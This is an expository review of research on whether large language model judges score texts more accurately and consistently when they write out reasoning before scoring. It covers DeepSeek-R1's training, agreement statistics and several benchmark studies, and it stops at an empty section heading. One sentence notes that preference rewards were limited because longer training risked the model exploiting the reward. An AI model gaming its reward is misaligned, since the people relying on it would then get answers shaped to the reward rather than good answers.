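# Does reasoning before scoring make language-model judges more consistent and better justified?

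## How a language model gives a score, directly or after reasoning

An LLM judge is a large language model that scores, grades or compares texts, such as student essays or the translations, summaries and chatbot answers that other models produce. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, give the usual reasons for using one: human raters are slow and expensive, and older automatic measures, many of which compare a text with a reference text, do badly where many different answers would be good. A judge may score one text at a time (pointwise judging) or choose between two (pairwise judging).

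A judge can score without writing any reasoning first, which is called direct scoring, or it can write out its reasoning and then score. Reasoning first has become more common since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that writes at length before it answers. The extra text takes time and money to produce, and researchers disagree about its benefits.

### One summary, three judges

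An invented news item reads: "The council voted on Tuesday to close the ferry terminal until March. Repairs will cost £2 million, and a bus will cover the route in the meantime." A model summarises it as "The council voted on Tuesday to close the ferry terminal in March. Repairs will cost £2 million, and a bus will cover the route." The summary has "in March" instead of "until March", which would mislead anyone planning a winter crossing. The task is to score the summary from 1 to 5 for factual consistency, which means how true it is to its source.

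A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. When the prompt asks for a bare score, the score is the first token the model generates. For the direct judge, which outputs "4", the probabilities might be 0.55 for 4, 0.25 for 3, 0.15 for 5 and 0.05 for 2. This spread of probability over the possible scores is the judgment distribution.

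A setting called the sampling temperature determines how the software picks a token. At temperature 0, it takes the most likely token, so the output is 4. At temperature 1, it draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities, so the same judge will give the same summary a 4 about 55% of the time and a 3 about 25% of the time. Another option is to average the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, which here gives 3.8. G-Eval, a scoring method from 2023, does something similar. According to Haldar and Hockenmaier, it samples GPT-4 twenty times at temperature 1 and weights the scores by their probabilities.

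The explaining judge may be the same model with a different prompt, which asks for an explanation and then a score. The model is instruction-tuned, meaning that it was trained to follow requests, and it reasons at length only when asked. It might write: "The vote, the cost and the bus match the article. The closure date does not: the terminal is closed until March, not from March." Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is called a chain of thought. The model then computes the score's probabilities from all the text so far, including its explanation, and 2 may now be by far the most likely score. The explanation may also have concentrated the judgment distribution on a single score, which matters to the case for direct scoring.

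If the explanation had stopped after its first sentence, the judge would probably have given a 5. An explanation can therefore improve a score, but a poor one can make it worse. A judge that gives its score first and explains afterwards is still scoring directly, because the explanation comes too late to affect the score. A judge's rationale consists of the reasons it states for its score, whether before or after giving it.

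A reasoning-trained judge such as DeepSeek-R1 explains its reasoning without being asked. It first writes a trace of hundreds or thousands of tokens inside a marked block, and then its answer. For the ferry summary, the judge might go through the three facts, overlook "in March", return to the article, correct the slip, and then weigh a 2 against a 3. *DeepSeek-R1 vs. o3-mini* (Larionov, Takeshita and colleagues, 2025) prints part of a similar real trace, in which R1 checks a German translation phrase by phrase. R1 marks a wrong name for the agency Statistics Norway as a critical error, "further south" in place of "furthest south" as a major one, and an awkward phrase as a minor one.

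### Training a model to reason

DeepSeek started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a very large model that had so far learned only to continue text. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe what came next. They gave the model problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a program can check, and had it write 16 attempts at each. An attempt earned a reward if its final answer was correct and if its reasoning sat inside the marked block. Nothing rewarded the content of the reasoning. The algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

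advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and only correctness counts, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. Over about 10,000 such steps, the model's score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and habits such as rechecking a step and trying another approach became more frequent, although DeepSeek had supplied no worked solutions for this stage.

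This stage produced R1-Zero, whose output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning and a further round of reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that DeepSeek then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. A last round of reinforcement learning combined checkable problems with rewards for answers that people would find helpful and harmless. To help produce those rewards, DeepSeek used V3 as a judge. V3 compared each pair of answers four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept the pairs with a clear difference. The random order guarded against position bias, the tendency to prefer an answer because of its position in the prompt.

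The preference rewards applied only in the last 400 of that round's 1,700 steps, because longer training on them risked teaching the model to exploit the reward. Guo and colleagues say that a reliable reward is hard to build for a task such as writing. Scoring a summary is more like writing than algebra in this respect, because no program can check whether 2 was the right score. R1 learned to reason mostly by practising on a different sort of problem, so experiments are needed to find out how well its reasoning carries over to judging.

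By late 2026 leading models reason by default, so direct scoring often means switching the reasoning off, which some models do not allow. Anthropic's *Thinking* documentation page lists reasoning as on by default in every Claude model from Claude 5 onwards, and as impossible to disable in several of them, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2. Users never receive the raw chain of thought, only a summary that another model writes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, a prompt line such as "answer directly without deliberating" did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, and its default effort is high. In the same guide, Anthropic tells developers to leave the temperature setting out of their requests.

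Even a careful "no reasoning" condition can include some reasoning. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) compared 21 judges in March and April 2026. They wanted to run all of them without reasoning and had to configure this model by model. They set GPT-5.4 to no reasoning effort, but Gemini 3.1 Pro still had an allowance of 128 tokens. For MiniMax M2.7, they listed no suppression of reasoning and noted that its output was verbose.

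### Three comparisons that look alike

"Does reasoning help?" can stand for three different experiments, and their results do not mean the same thing.

The simplest test compares two prompts. A researcher asks a model for a bare score, then asks the same model to explain its judgment before scoring. The model's weights (the numbers learned in training) are the same both times, so any difference comes from the prompt and the text the model writes in reply. But the reasoning tested is usually a few sentences from an instruction-tuned model, so a null result is weak evidence about models with long training in reasoning. The longer prompt may also change the scores independently of the reasoning, for instance if it lists criteria that the short one lacks. The comparison fails with a model that reasons by default, because hidden reasoning comes before the score under both prompts.

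The sibling comparison sets a reasoning-trained model against the instruction-tuned model closest to it. Larionov and colleagues did this with R1 and V3, among other pairs, on translations and summaries. R1 and V3 differ in more than reasoning, because each had substantial training that the other lacked. Guo and colleagues explain in the preprint of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that R1 was trained from V3-Base, not from the finished V3, and shares some of V3's fine-tuning data. If R1 scores summaries worse than V3, the cause may be the reasoning trace or anything else in those 800,000 examples and the reward stages around them.

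V3 is not a clean control either, because even when it scores directly, it has already learned from a reasoning model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek trained V3 on the output of an R1-series model, a process called distillation, and so passed on some of that model's patterns of verification and reflection.

Other pairs in the same study have other weaknesses. Some match a Llama or Qwen model with a "distilled R1" of the same size. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek made these distilled models by fine-tuning ordinary ones on R1's output (about 800,000 examples for the Qwen versions), without applying reinforcement learning to them. Such a pair tests whether imitating R1 makes a model a better judge. The pairing of OpenAI's o3-mini with GPT-4o-mini rests on a guess about their sizes, as Larionov and colleagues admit, because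 OpenAI has published neither. The sibling comparison is still the right one for someone choosing between two available models, but it is weak evidence about why one judges better than the other.

A hybrid model, such as Alibaba's Qwen3 from April 2025, allows a switch comparison, in which the same weights are used with reasoning on and off. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a training stage that mixes examples with and without reasoning, so that a flag in the prompt can select the mode. Reasoning is on by default. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026) explains that, to turn it off, the software fills in an empty reasoning block, after which the model has learned to respond directly. Because the weights and nearly the whole prompt stay fixed, this comparison comes closest to isolating the effect of the written reasoning. However, each mode had its own training examples,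 so turning reasoning off switches the model to a different learned way of answering rather than only removing a part of the same process.

Reasoning also creates practical problems, the worst of which is running into a limit on output length. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B on school mathematics problems with a cap of 256 tokens on reasoning and answer combined. The model solved 87.5% with reasoning off and 18.0% with reasoning on. Nearly all the reasoning responses (98.6%) hit the cap, and the few that finished were all correct. The two modes reached equal accuracy only at a cap of 2,048 tokens. A judge whose reasoning is cut off by such a limit will look unreliable even if its judgment is sound.

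In the same experiment, the model still wrote 153 tokens on average at the largest cap with reasoning off. The answer to each problem is a single number, so most of those tokens must have been working or explanation. To get direct scoring from a hybrid model, the prompt must therefore ask for the score first, in addition to the reasoning block being switched off.

The way reasoning is turned off can also affect accuracy. *S1Arena-MM* (2026), which tested models that take images and video, compared the official off setting with a prompt that leaves reasoning on but supplies an empty thought. The two prompts are identical for the Qwen3.5 models. They differ slightly for other models, including Qwen3.8-27B and the Gemma 4 models, and there the empty thought lowered accuracy by 2.0 to 6.4 percentage points. A study that used the empty thought as its baseline could mistake this difference for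 a benefit of reasoning.

### Measuring agreement

Agreement is how closely a judge's scores match human raters' scores or labels known to be correct. Studies measure it in several ways, and figures from different measures can't be compared directly.

Accuracy, or exact match, is the share of items on which the judge and the human give the same verdict. It is easy to understand and treats all disagreements equally, so if the human gives a 5, a judge's 4 counts as just as wrong as a 1.

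Rank correlation depends only on the order of the scores. Larionov and colleagues use one such measure, Kendall's tau, for summaries. Leaving ties aside, tau is the share of pairs that the judge and the human put in the same order minus the share they put in the opposite order, so it runs from −1 to 1. If humans give three summaries 1, 2 and 4, and the judge gives them 2, 3 and 5, accuracy is zero because no score matches, but tau is 1 because the order is the same. This judge correctly picks out the best summary, but with a pass mark of 3 it would pass the second summary, which the humans would fail.

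Neither measure allows for luck in the way that Cohen's kappa does. Kappa sets the observed agreement, p_o, against the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own mix of verdicts, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Suppose two raters mark 100 essays as pass or fail. Each passes 80, and they agree on 74. If each had passed 80 at random, they would both pass an essay with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both fail it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. Kappa measures how far the raters get from chance agreement to perfect agreement, which here is (0.74 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.19. If each had passed only half the essays, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 74% agreement would give a kappa of 0.48.

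Correcting for chance can show that a high rate of agreement is a poor result. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of a label that applies to 95% of items. Two raters would agree about 90.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can handle more than two raters and missing data, and it can give large disagreements more weight than small ones, which suits scores from 1 to 5. The usual threshold for good agreement is 0.8. Alpha can also measure self-consistency, which is whether a judge gives the same score when it judges the same item again, if the repeated runs are treated as separate raters.

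How much agreement a study reports depends heavily on the measure it uses. MT-Bench is a set of chatbot conversations in which raters prefer one model, prefer the other, or call a tie. Haldar and Hockenmaier found that human raters on it reach an accuracy of 0.827 but an alpha of only 0.478. Norman and colleagues saw a similar gap for all 21 of their judges. The best on kappa, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had an exact match of 0.849 and a kappa of 0.511. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that does not fully explain it. With three equally common verdicts, an agreement of 0.849 would give a kappa of about 0.77. Their exact-match figure also leaves out the pairs that humans called a tie, while the kappa presumably includes them, which would account for much of the remaining gap.

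Human disagreement also limits how closely any judge can match human scores. On SummEval, a benchmark of news summaries with human scores from 1 to 5, Haldar and Hockenmaier measured agreement among experts (alpha) at 0.798 for factual consistency and 0.398 for relevance. A judge that agrees poorly with experts on relevance may still agree with them about as well as another expert would.

### Agreement, consistency and justification

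A "better" judge could be one whose scores match those of good human raters (agreement), one that gives the same score each time (consistency), or one that gives sound reasons for its score (justification). The reasons should be true of the text and support the score, and they should also be the ones that produced it. This last property, faithfulness, needs separate tests because a rationale can read well even if it didn't influence the score.

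A judge can have any one of the three without the others. Suppose experts give the ferry summary a 2, and three judges each score it five times.

- The steady judge gives 4 every time and remarks that all the facts match the article. It is perfectly consistent, and both its score and its reason are wrong.
- The erratic judge gives 1, 3, 2, 1 and 3. Its average is exactly the experts' 2, but a single run is little use, and the fault it names is the repair cost, which the summary got right.
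- The lenient judge finds the March error every time and marks the summary down because of it, by one point on some runs and by two on others. The reason is true and did produce the score, yet the score wavers between 4 and 3 and never reaches 2.

A judge can be consistent but inaccurate. Norman and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning off, on JudgeBench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is objectively better. Its verdicts were highly consistent across repeated runs, with an alpha of 0.979, but their agreement with the correct labels was low, with a kappa of 0.289. It also changed its verdict on 37% of the pairs when the order of the two answers was swapped. A judge can also reason soundly but give a poor score. In one of the R1 traces that Larionov and colleagues examined, the model identified two minor faults in a translation, then rated them as more serious than they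 were.

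## The case that reasoning makes a better judge

Researchers who favour reasoning point out that judging takes several steps. To score the ferry summary for factual consistency, a judge must pick out each claim, find the matching passage in the article, compare the two and decide how much any mismatch matters. Maths solutions need even more checking, because a wrong step can look fine until someone works it through. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token, so a direct judge has to finish all its checking by the time it outputs its first token, while a judge that reasons first can spread the checking over many tokens.

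A direct judge must give a score even if it hasn't managed the checks. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) explain direct judges' errors on hard comparisons by suggesting that they then rely on features that are easy to detect, such as length or a confident tone. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) speculate that training in reasoning teaches a model problem-solving habits that are also useful for checking somebody else's solution. In one judge's traces on a programming problem, they found it working out what a step of the code did, looking for edge cases, rechecking its own assessment and going back to the problem statement.

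If they are right, reasoning should help most where checking takes many steps and least where the better text is obvious. It also shouldn't help a model that is too weak to carry out the steps.

### The first LLM judges

Two papers from 2023 made chain-of-thought reasoning a standard part of LLM judging, though neither compared scoring with written reasoning to scoring without it.

In *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), the phrase refers to a list of evaluation steps, not to reasoning about the text. The researchers gave GPT-4 a task and a criterion, such as coherence, and had it write the steps: identify the article's main points, compare the summary with them, and assign a score from 1 to 5. They then put the same list into the prompt for every summary, above a form for scores only. The judge writes nothing about the summary before scoring it, so G-Eval is a direct judge with fuller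 instructions.

The steps slightly raised the average Spearman rank correlation with human ratings on SummEval, from 0.500 to 0.514. When Liu and colleagues removed both the steps and the description of the task and criteria, the correlation fell to 0.479. The description therefore raised the correlation slightly more than the steps did, and both results measure the effect of changing the prompt.

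*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) came closer to testing the effect of reasoning. Under its standard prompt, the judge compares two answers, writes a short explanation and then gives a verdict. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of votes, and the experts agreed with each other on 81%. But the study didn't include a version of the prompt for the verdict alone, so we don't know how much the explanation contributed to GPT-4's agreement with the experts.

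Their evidence for reasoning comes from ten maths questions. GPT-4 judged a pair of answers to each question in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20 judgments. One question was to find the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 found the correct total, $280, when asked only to solve the problem. When judging answers of $115 and $295, it first declared $295 correct, then wrote out the right subtotals of $100, $90 and $90 but added them up to $295.

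Zheng and colleagues then told GPT-4 to solve each problem itself before comparing the answers, and the failures fell from 14 to 6. In many cases it still copied a mistake from the answers in its prompt. So they had it solve the problem separately, without seeing the answers, and gave it that solution as a reference. This reduced the failures to 3. Ten questions are very few, but the results fit the argument. They also suggest that a judge's working is more useful if the judge does it before seeing the answers.

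### Switching reasoning on in small models

The cleanest evidence for this side comes from Jayarao and colleagues, who published a comparison of the same models with reasoning on and off in September 2025. They tested Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (weights) on RewardBench, a set of requests that each come with a better and a worse answer. Its four categories are Chat, Chat Hard (where the differences are subtle), Safety, and Reasoning (maths and programming). Each model judged every pair of answers in both orders, with the same prompt whether reasoning was on or off. The sampling settings differed slightly because Qwen recommends different ones for each mode.

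They also gave the direct judges four kinds of help, to see whether something other than reasoning would help as much. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy in per cent and its computation as a multiple of the plain direct judge's.

| 4B judge | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning off | 95.1 | 60.1 | 84.2 | 77.1 | 1 |
| Off, with seven judged examples | 94.3 | 69.4 | 91.7 | 79.2 | 7.2–9.0 |
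| Off, with a rubric | 93.2 | 68.9 | 95.3 | 78.5 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Off, with a reference answer | 95.1 | 70.3 | 90.0 | 85.7 | 1.2–1.6 |
| Off, with repeated voting | 96.1 | 61.7 | 84.5 | 77.8 | 3.0 |
| Reasoning on | 96.1 | 78.8 | 87.7 | 96.1 | 1.5–2.5 |

Reasoning raised accuracy by about 19 points in both the Chat Hard and Reasoning categories, 3.5 in Safety and 1 in Chat, where the judge was already right 95% of the time without it. It also turned few correct verdicts into wrong ones. In the Reasoning category, the judge got 16.6% of items right only with reasoning and 1.7% only without it. The figures were 22.5% and 4.0% in Chat Hard, and 2.7% and 1.8% in Chat, where new errors mostly offset the gains.

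Jayarao and colleagues stress the comparison between reasoning and adding seven judged examples to the prompt. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points, while the examples raised it by 4.5 and used several times as much computation because they made the prompt so long. A reference answer was a stronger alternative, raising the average by 6.2 points with less computation than reasoning. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the references, so the 4B judge had a much stronger model's solution to work from, and the computation figures leave out the writing of those references. Even with a reference, the judge scored 10 points lower on the Reasoning category than it did with reasoning on and no reference. Voting added less than a point on average, presumably because a direct judge that is wrong about a pair tends to be wrong again.

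The computation figures count arithmetic operations, so they understate how much longer a user waits when the model reasons. A processor can handle the tokens of a long prompt in parallel, but it has to generate a reasoning trace one token at a time.

Safety is the exception. The rubric, a written list of criteria, beat reasoning there by 7.6 points, and the examples and the reference answer beat it too. With the 1.7B model, reasoning made almost no difference to Safety accuracy (71.6% and 71.7%), while a rubric raised it to 84.5%. Jayarao and colleagues attribute this to the task, since judging safety means applying a policy, and the rubric states what a proper refusal contains and when refusing is itself a fault. A judge that hasn't been given the policy can't work it out by reasoning. The main results don't include a judge with both a rubric and reasoning, a combination many people would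 want to use.

Model size mattered as much as the argument implies. With reasoning on, the 1.7B model scored 60.1% on Chat Hard and 86.9% on Reasoning. The 4B model with reasoning off scored the same on Chat Hard and nearly 10 points lower on Reasoning. Turning reasoning on raised the 0.6B model's score from 64.0% to 83.0% on Chat and from 51.5% to 70.3% on Reasoning. But the 0.6B model reached only 46.6% on Chat Hard and 48.1% on Safety, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

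Those two scores may understate the 0.6B model's accuracy, because with reasoning on it failed to give its verdict in the required format on 7.0% of Chat Hard items and 4.3% of Safety items. If these failures count as errors, the model was right on about half of the verdicts it gave, which is no better than guessing. Either way, Jayarao and colleagues are justified in warning against judges this small.

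The 4B model's gains also held in other languages. On a random fifth of M-RewardBench, which covers 23 languages, reasoning raised average accuracy from 75.6% to 84.5%, and the average rose in every language. Over half of the gain came from the Reasoning category, where accuracy rose from 73.3% to 93.6%, while Chat accuracy again stayed at about 94%. Simplified Chinese gained the least, 4.8 points, and its Chat accuracy fell from 96.3% to 85.2%, though the sample is so small that this drop could be noise. In a separate experiment in English, the reasoning judge was also harder to mislead with irrelevant cues.

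### Spending more computation on each judgment

If reasoning helps because it leaves room for checking, more reasoning should help more. Kim and colleagues (first posted March 2025) tested this with models trained to reason but not to judge. Most of their results come from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, such as QwQ-32B and a 32B Qwen model distilled from R1.

The judge can assess an answer as a whole. It receives the problem and the answer, writes its reasoning, and outputs 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The score comes from the probabilities of those two tokens:

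score = P(1) / (P(0) + P(1))

If the model gives 1 a probability of 0.6 and 0 a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. The judge can also score an answer step by step. Another model splits the answer into steps, and the judge writes a separate trace for each one, ending in a 1 or a 0. Its prompt for each step includes the problem and all the earlier steps. Kim and colleagues combine the step scores into one and, in their fullest version, average that with the score for the whole answer.

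They tried the step-by-step method on ProcessBench, which has 3,400 solutions to maths problems, written by 12 models and marked by people. The judge must find the first wrong step, if there is one. The measure, F1, runs here from 0 to 100 and falls if the judge flags a sound step, misses an error or puts it in the wrong place. The distilled 32B model improved with each increase in computation:

- One trace for the whole solution gave an F1 of 75.5.
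- Eight such traces and a majority vote gave 77.8.
- One trace for each step gave 78.6, at a similar cost to the eight votes, because the solutions average 7.6 steps.
- Eight traces for each step, or about 60 per solution, gave 82.8.

The number of separate checks increases down this list, so the result doesn't show that a judge does better by reasoning for longer in a single trace. The benefit also varies with the kind of problem. Checking each step separately lowered the same model's F1 from 83.9 to 80.3 on GSM8K, the school-level part of ProcessBench, but raised it from 67.7 to 75.0 on the competition problems of Omni-MATH. F1 may have fallen on the easy problems because the judge was too strict, since Kim and colleagues found in another experiment that a step-by-step judge rarely passes a wrong answer but rejects more right ones.

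Splitting up the work also helped a model without training in long reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct rose from 45.0 with one trace to 60.0 with a separate trace for each step. This supports the idea that judging takes several steps, whichever model does it. Both this model and the distilled model wrote out their reasoning before scoring, so the gap between 45.0 and the distilled model's 75.5 isn't a comparison of direct scoring with reasoning.

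The direct judges were process reward models, which train on solutions with each step marked right or wrong and then score every step without writing anything. The best of them, with 72 billion parameters, had an F1 of 78.3, higher than the distilled model's score with either a single trace or eight votes. The 32B reasoning judges beat it only when they checked each step separately, and by more than a point only when they also used voting. Reasoning made up for a smaller model and the lack of training as a judge, but it took many passes.

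Kim and colleagues then used their judges to pick the best of several answers to a problem, on seven benchmarks of maths, science and programming. At a similar total computational cost, reasoning judges choosing from 8 answers did better than direct judges choosing from 64, by 4.3 to 6.6%. In their abstract, they claim only that extra computation on judging "can be as effective" as extra computation on writing answers. Reasoning judges had the clearest advantage in programming, where direct judges often picked worse answers as the number of candidates grew. A bigger pool contains more wrong answers that the judge scores too highly. But many of the step-scoring direct judges had been trained only on maths, so programming was an unfair test of direct scoring in general.

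Kim and colleagues chose maths and programming because answers are easy to verify and reasoning models are good at them. RewardBench is broader, but its Reasoning category accounted for 45% of the 4B model's total gain across the four categories. The evidence for reasoning therefore comes mostly from small and medium-sized models, and from items that have a right answer. A much larger model might get many of the same items right without writing out its reasoning, and a judge of essays or summaries often has no comparable answer to verify.

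### Judging clinical summaries

One comparison favours reasoning models as judges of texts without an answer key. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had models score summaries of patients' records, written for a doctor about to see the patient. The models used the same questionnaire that seven physicians had already used to score the summaries. It covered nine attributes, including accuracy, thoroughness and organisation, most of them scored from 1 to 5. For the 40 summaries in the test set, Croxford and colleagues compared the physicians' median scores with the median of seven runs by each model.

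Their main measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), where 1 is perfect agreement. The version they used ignores a constant difference in scores, so it does not penalise a judge that is always one point too generous, whereas Krippendorff's alpha does. The table gives both measures for judges that saw no worked examples.

| Judge | ICC (95% interval) | Alpha | Seconds per summary |
|---|---|---|---|
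| o3-mini (reasoning-trained) | 0.803 (0.753–0.842) | 0.665 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning-trained) | 0.762 (0.703–0.810) | 0.613 | 35 |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 0.733 (0.667–0.786) | 0.429 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 0.730 (0.663–0.784) | 0.574 | 12 |
| Qwen 32B distilled from R1 | 0.721 (0.651–0.777) | 0.554 | 25 |

The two reasoning-trained models rank highest on both measures. Adding five worked examples raised o3-mini's ICC further, to 0.818, but lowered GPT-4o's to 0.698. R1's lead over GPT-4o is well within the margin of error, and the true margins are probably wider than those in the table, because the intervals appear to treat the many scores from each summary as independent. Croxford and colleagues also list a limit of 400 output tokens for R1, which may have put it at a disadvantage. If the limit included the reasoning, it would have cut many traces short.

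GPT-4o also wrote reasons, so this comparison does not test reasoning against direct scoring. In one case, physicians gave a summary a median score of 2 for how well it synthesised the records. GPT-4o gave it a 5 for "excellent synthesis". o3-mini gave it a 2 on the grounds that it loosely grouped separate statements without identifying the urgent problem for an emergency doctor. Across the test set, o3-mini's advantage over GPT-4o was largest on citation, organisation and synthesis. Scoring those attributes means comparing the summary with several sets of notes, which is a kind of checking even though no single score is provably right. But the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning, so the source of the advantage is uncertain.

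Other results in the study suggest that more reasoning is not always better. The distilled Qwen model did no better than GPT-4o, and a Llama 8B model distilled from R1 had an ICC of 0.183, compared with 0.332 for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. When Croxford and colleagues had several copies of o3-mini discuss a summary before settling on scores, the ICC was 0.768, lower than for one copy alone. In one discussion, two copies each gave 5 for organisation and a third adopted their consensus. Working alone, o3-mini had flagged an event out of order and given a 3, which was the physicians' median.

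A second test used 31 summaries of patients' diagnoses from a different set of hospital records. The ICC was 0.710 for o3-mini, 0.687 for R1 and 0.596 for Mixtral, though extra training on human ratings raised Mixtral's to 0.666. Two small sets of summaries are not enough to show how clinical judges compare in general. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* cautions that a judge's agreement with experts may change with the task, the model, the prompt and the criteria.

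## The case that a direct score is as good or better

An experienced marker often knows that an essay is a 4 before they can list the reasons. Researchers who favour direct scoring think much of an LLM judge's work is like this. A model learns from vast amounts of good and bad writing, and later training on human preferences teaches it which answers people like. A direct score draws on all of this at once. Giving a summary "3 out of 5 for relevance" doesn't involve a chain of steps that a reader could check line by line, as a proof does.

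On this view, writing out reasons can do harm in two ways. First, a judge required to explain its score may bring in considerations that hardly matter, and a trivial fault that takes three sentences to describe may end up counting for too much. Second, writing an explanation can discard uncertainty. A judge that scores directly and is undecided between a 3 and a 4 splits its probability between them, but after it writes a paragraph in favour of a 4, nearly all the probability is on 4. Larionov and colleagues cite earlier findings that a chain of thought can lower performance when putting a problem into words complicates it needlessly.

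The cautious claim is that language-model judges agree with human raters as well, or nearly as well, when they leave out the reasoning, and the bolder claim is that they agree better.

### Reasoning models against their ordinary siblings

In 2025, Larionov and colleagues compared five reasoning models with ordinary ones on three datasets. SummEval has 1,600 summaries with human scores for coherence, factual consistency, relevance and fluency. Eval4NLP has summaries with one overall score each, and its human scores are not online, so no model can have memorised them. WMT23 has translations from English to German, Hebrew to English and Chinese to English, with errors marked by human raters.

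The table gives the reasoning model's agreement first and the ordinary model's second. The measure is Kendall's tau for summaries and the Pearson correlation for translations. The Pearson correlation is 1 when two sets of scores, plotted against each other, lie on a rising straight line.

| Reasoning / ordinary model | SummEval average | Factual consistency only | Eval4NLP | English–German | Hebrew–English | Chinese–English |
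|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 / V3 | 0.351 / 0.399 | 0.565 / 0.331 | 0.583 / 0.630 | 0.364 / 0.490 | 0.398 / 0.394 | 0.441 / 0.512 |
| Distilled Llama 70B / Llama 3.3 70B | 0.315 / 0.375 | 0.228 / 0.293 | 0.556 / 0.624 | 0.421 / 0.590 | 0.365 / 0.420 | 0.451 / 0.522 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B / Qwen2.5 32B | 0.355 / 0.393 | 0.540 / 0.449 | 0.564 / 0.619 | 0.388 / 0.521 | 0.338 / 0.390 | 0.465 / 0.519 |
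| Distilled Llama 8B / Llama 3.1 8B | 0.174 / 0.228 | 0.251 / 0.312 | 0.368 / 0.488 | 0.310 / 0.476 | 0.325 / 0.335 | 0.410 / 0.421 |
| o3-mini, high effort / GPT-4o-mini | 0.337 / 0.346 | 0.242 / 0.430 | 0.644 / 0.634 | 0.577 / 0.410 | 0.421 / 0.435 | 0.568 / 0.487 |

R1 and the three models distilled from it do worse than their non-reasoning counterparts in almost every comparison. The non-reasoning model wins 19 of the 20 comparisons in the table's first four rows, leaving out the separate column for factual consistency, which is already part of the SummEval average. In the remaining comparison, R1 leads V3 by 0.004. Memorised test data can't explain the pattern, because the gap is just as clear on Eval4NLP.

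The results for individual SummEval qualities only partly support the impression theory. On relevance, the ordinary model agrees better with the raters in all five pairs (0.446 for V3 against 0.303 for R1, for example). SummEval's experts also agree least with each other on relevance, so it is plausibly a quality that people judge by feel. Fluency should be an equally good example of such a quality, but there the reasoning model agrees better with the raters in three of the five pairs. In the V3 and R1 pair, V3 does better on fluency too (0.356 against 0.157).

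Reasoning may well have helped R1 check facts, but one cannot count on the same gain from another reasoning model. R1's figure for factual consistency, 0.565, is the highest in the study. This seems to favor reasoning before scoring, since checking claims against an article should benefit from written steps. The distilled Qwen model also improves on its non-reasoning counterpart, but the two distilled Llamas and o3-mini do worse than theirs. R1's lead over V3 also looks larger because V3 is unusually weak here, behind both Qwen2.5 32B and GPT-4o-mini.

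o3-mini allows a cleaner test, because its users can set how much it reasons. More effort made it a better judge of translations in two of the three language pairs. Its correlation with human raters rose from 0.471 at low effort to 0.517 at medium and 0.577 at high for English–German, and from 0.491 to 0.505 and 0.568 for Chinese–English. For Hebrew–English it stayed between 0.404 and 0.421, below GPT-4o-mini at every setting. On summaries, effort made no difference at all: the SummEval average was 0.335 at low effort and 0.337 at high, and Eval4NLP moved by 0.001. The same model that led the clinical judges of Croxford and colleagues only roughly matched GPT-4o-mini on news summaries, however long it reasoned.

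Larionov and colleagues also checked whether longer traces go with smaller errors, meaning scores closer to the human ones, and found that they do, but only slightly. The strongest correlation between trace length and the judge's error was −0.156, for o3-mini at high effort on summaries, so length accounted for about 2% of the variation in error. For R1 the correlations were −0.054 on summaries and −0.015 on translations. Length correlated much more strongly with the score itself, at −0.474 for o3-mini at high effort on translations. The judge wrote more about texts it scored lower, as one would expect when the task is to list errors. A long trace is therefore mostly a sign that the judge found many faults, whether or not a human would agree with them.

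One of R1's traces shows how a judge can find faults that aren't there. The source is a transcript of somebody rambling about how a colleague does "his little translation", and the German version has *kleine Übersetzung*. R1 records a major mistranslation on the grounds that "little" might refer to the manner of the work and not its size. It then finds the verb's position right for a subordinate clause, but decides that the clause is a main clause and records a major grammar error. The verb was in the right place. R1's score was −10, where 0 is perfect, but the human rater had marked no errors. Larionov and colleagues understate R1's mistake when they call these two minor faults that it overrated. A single trace can't show how often this happens, but it does show the mechanism that critics of reasoning have in mind.

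### What the "non-reasoning" judges wrote

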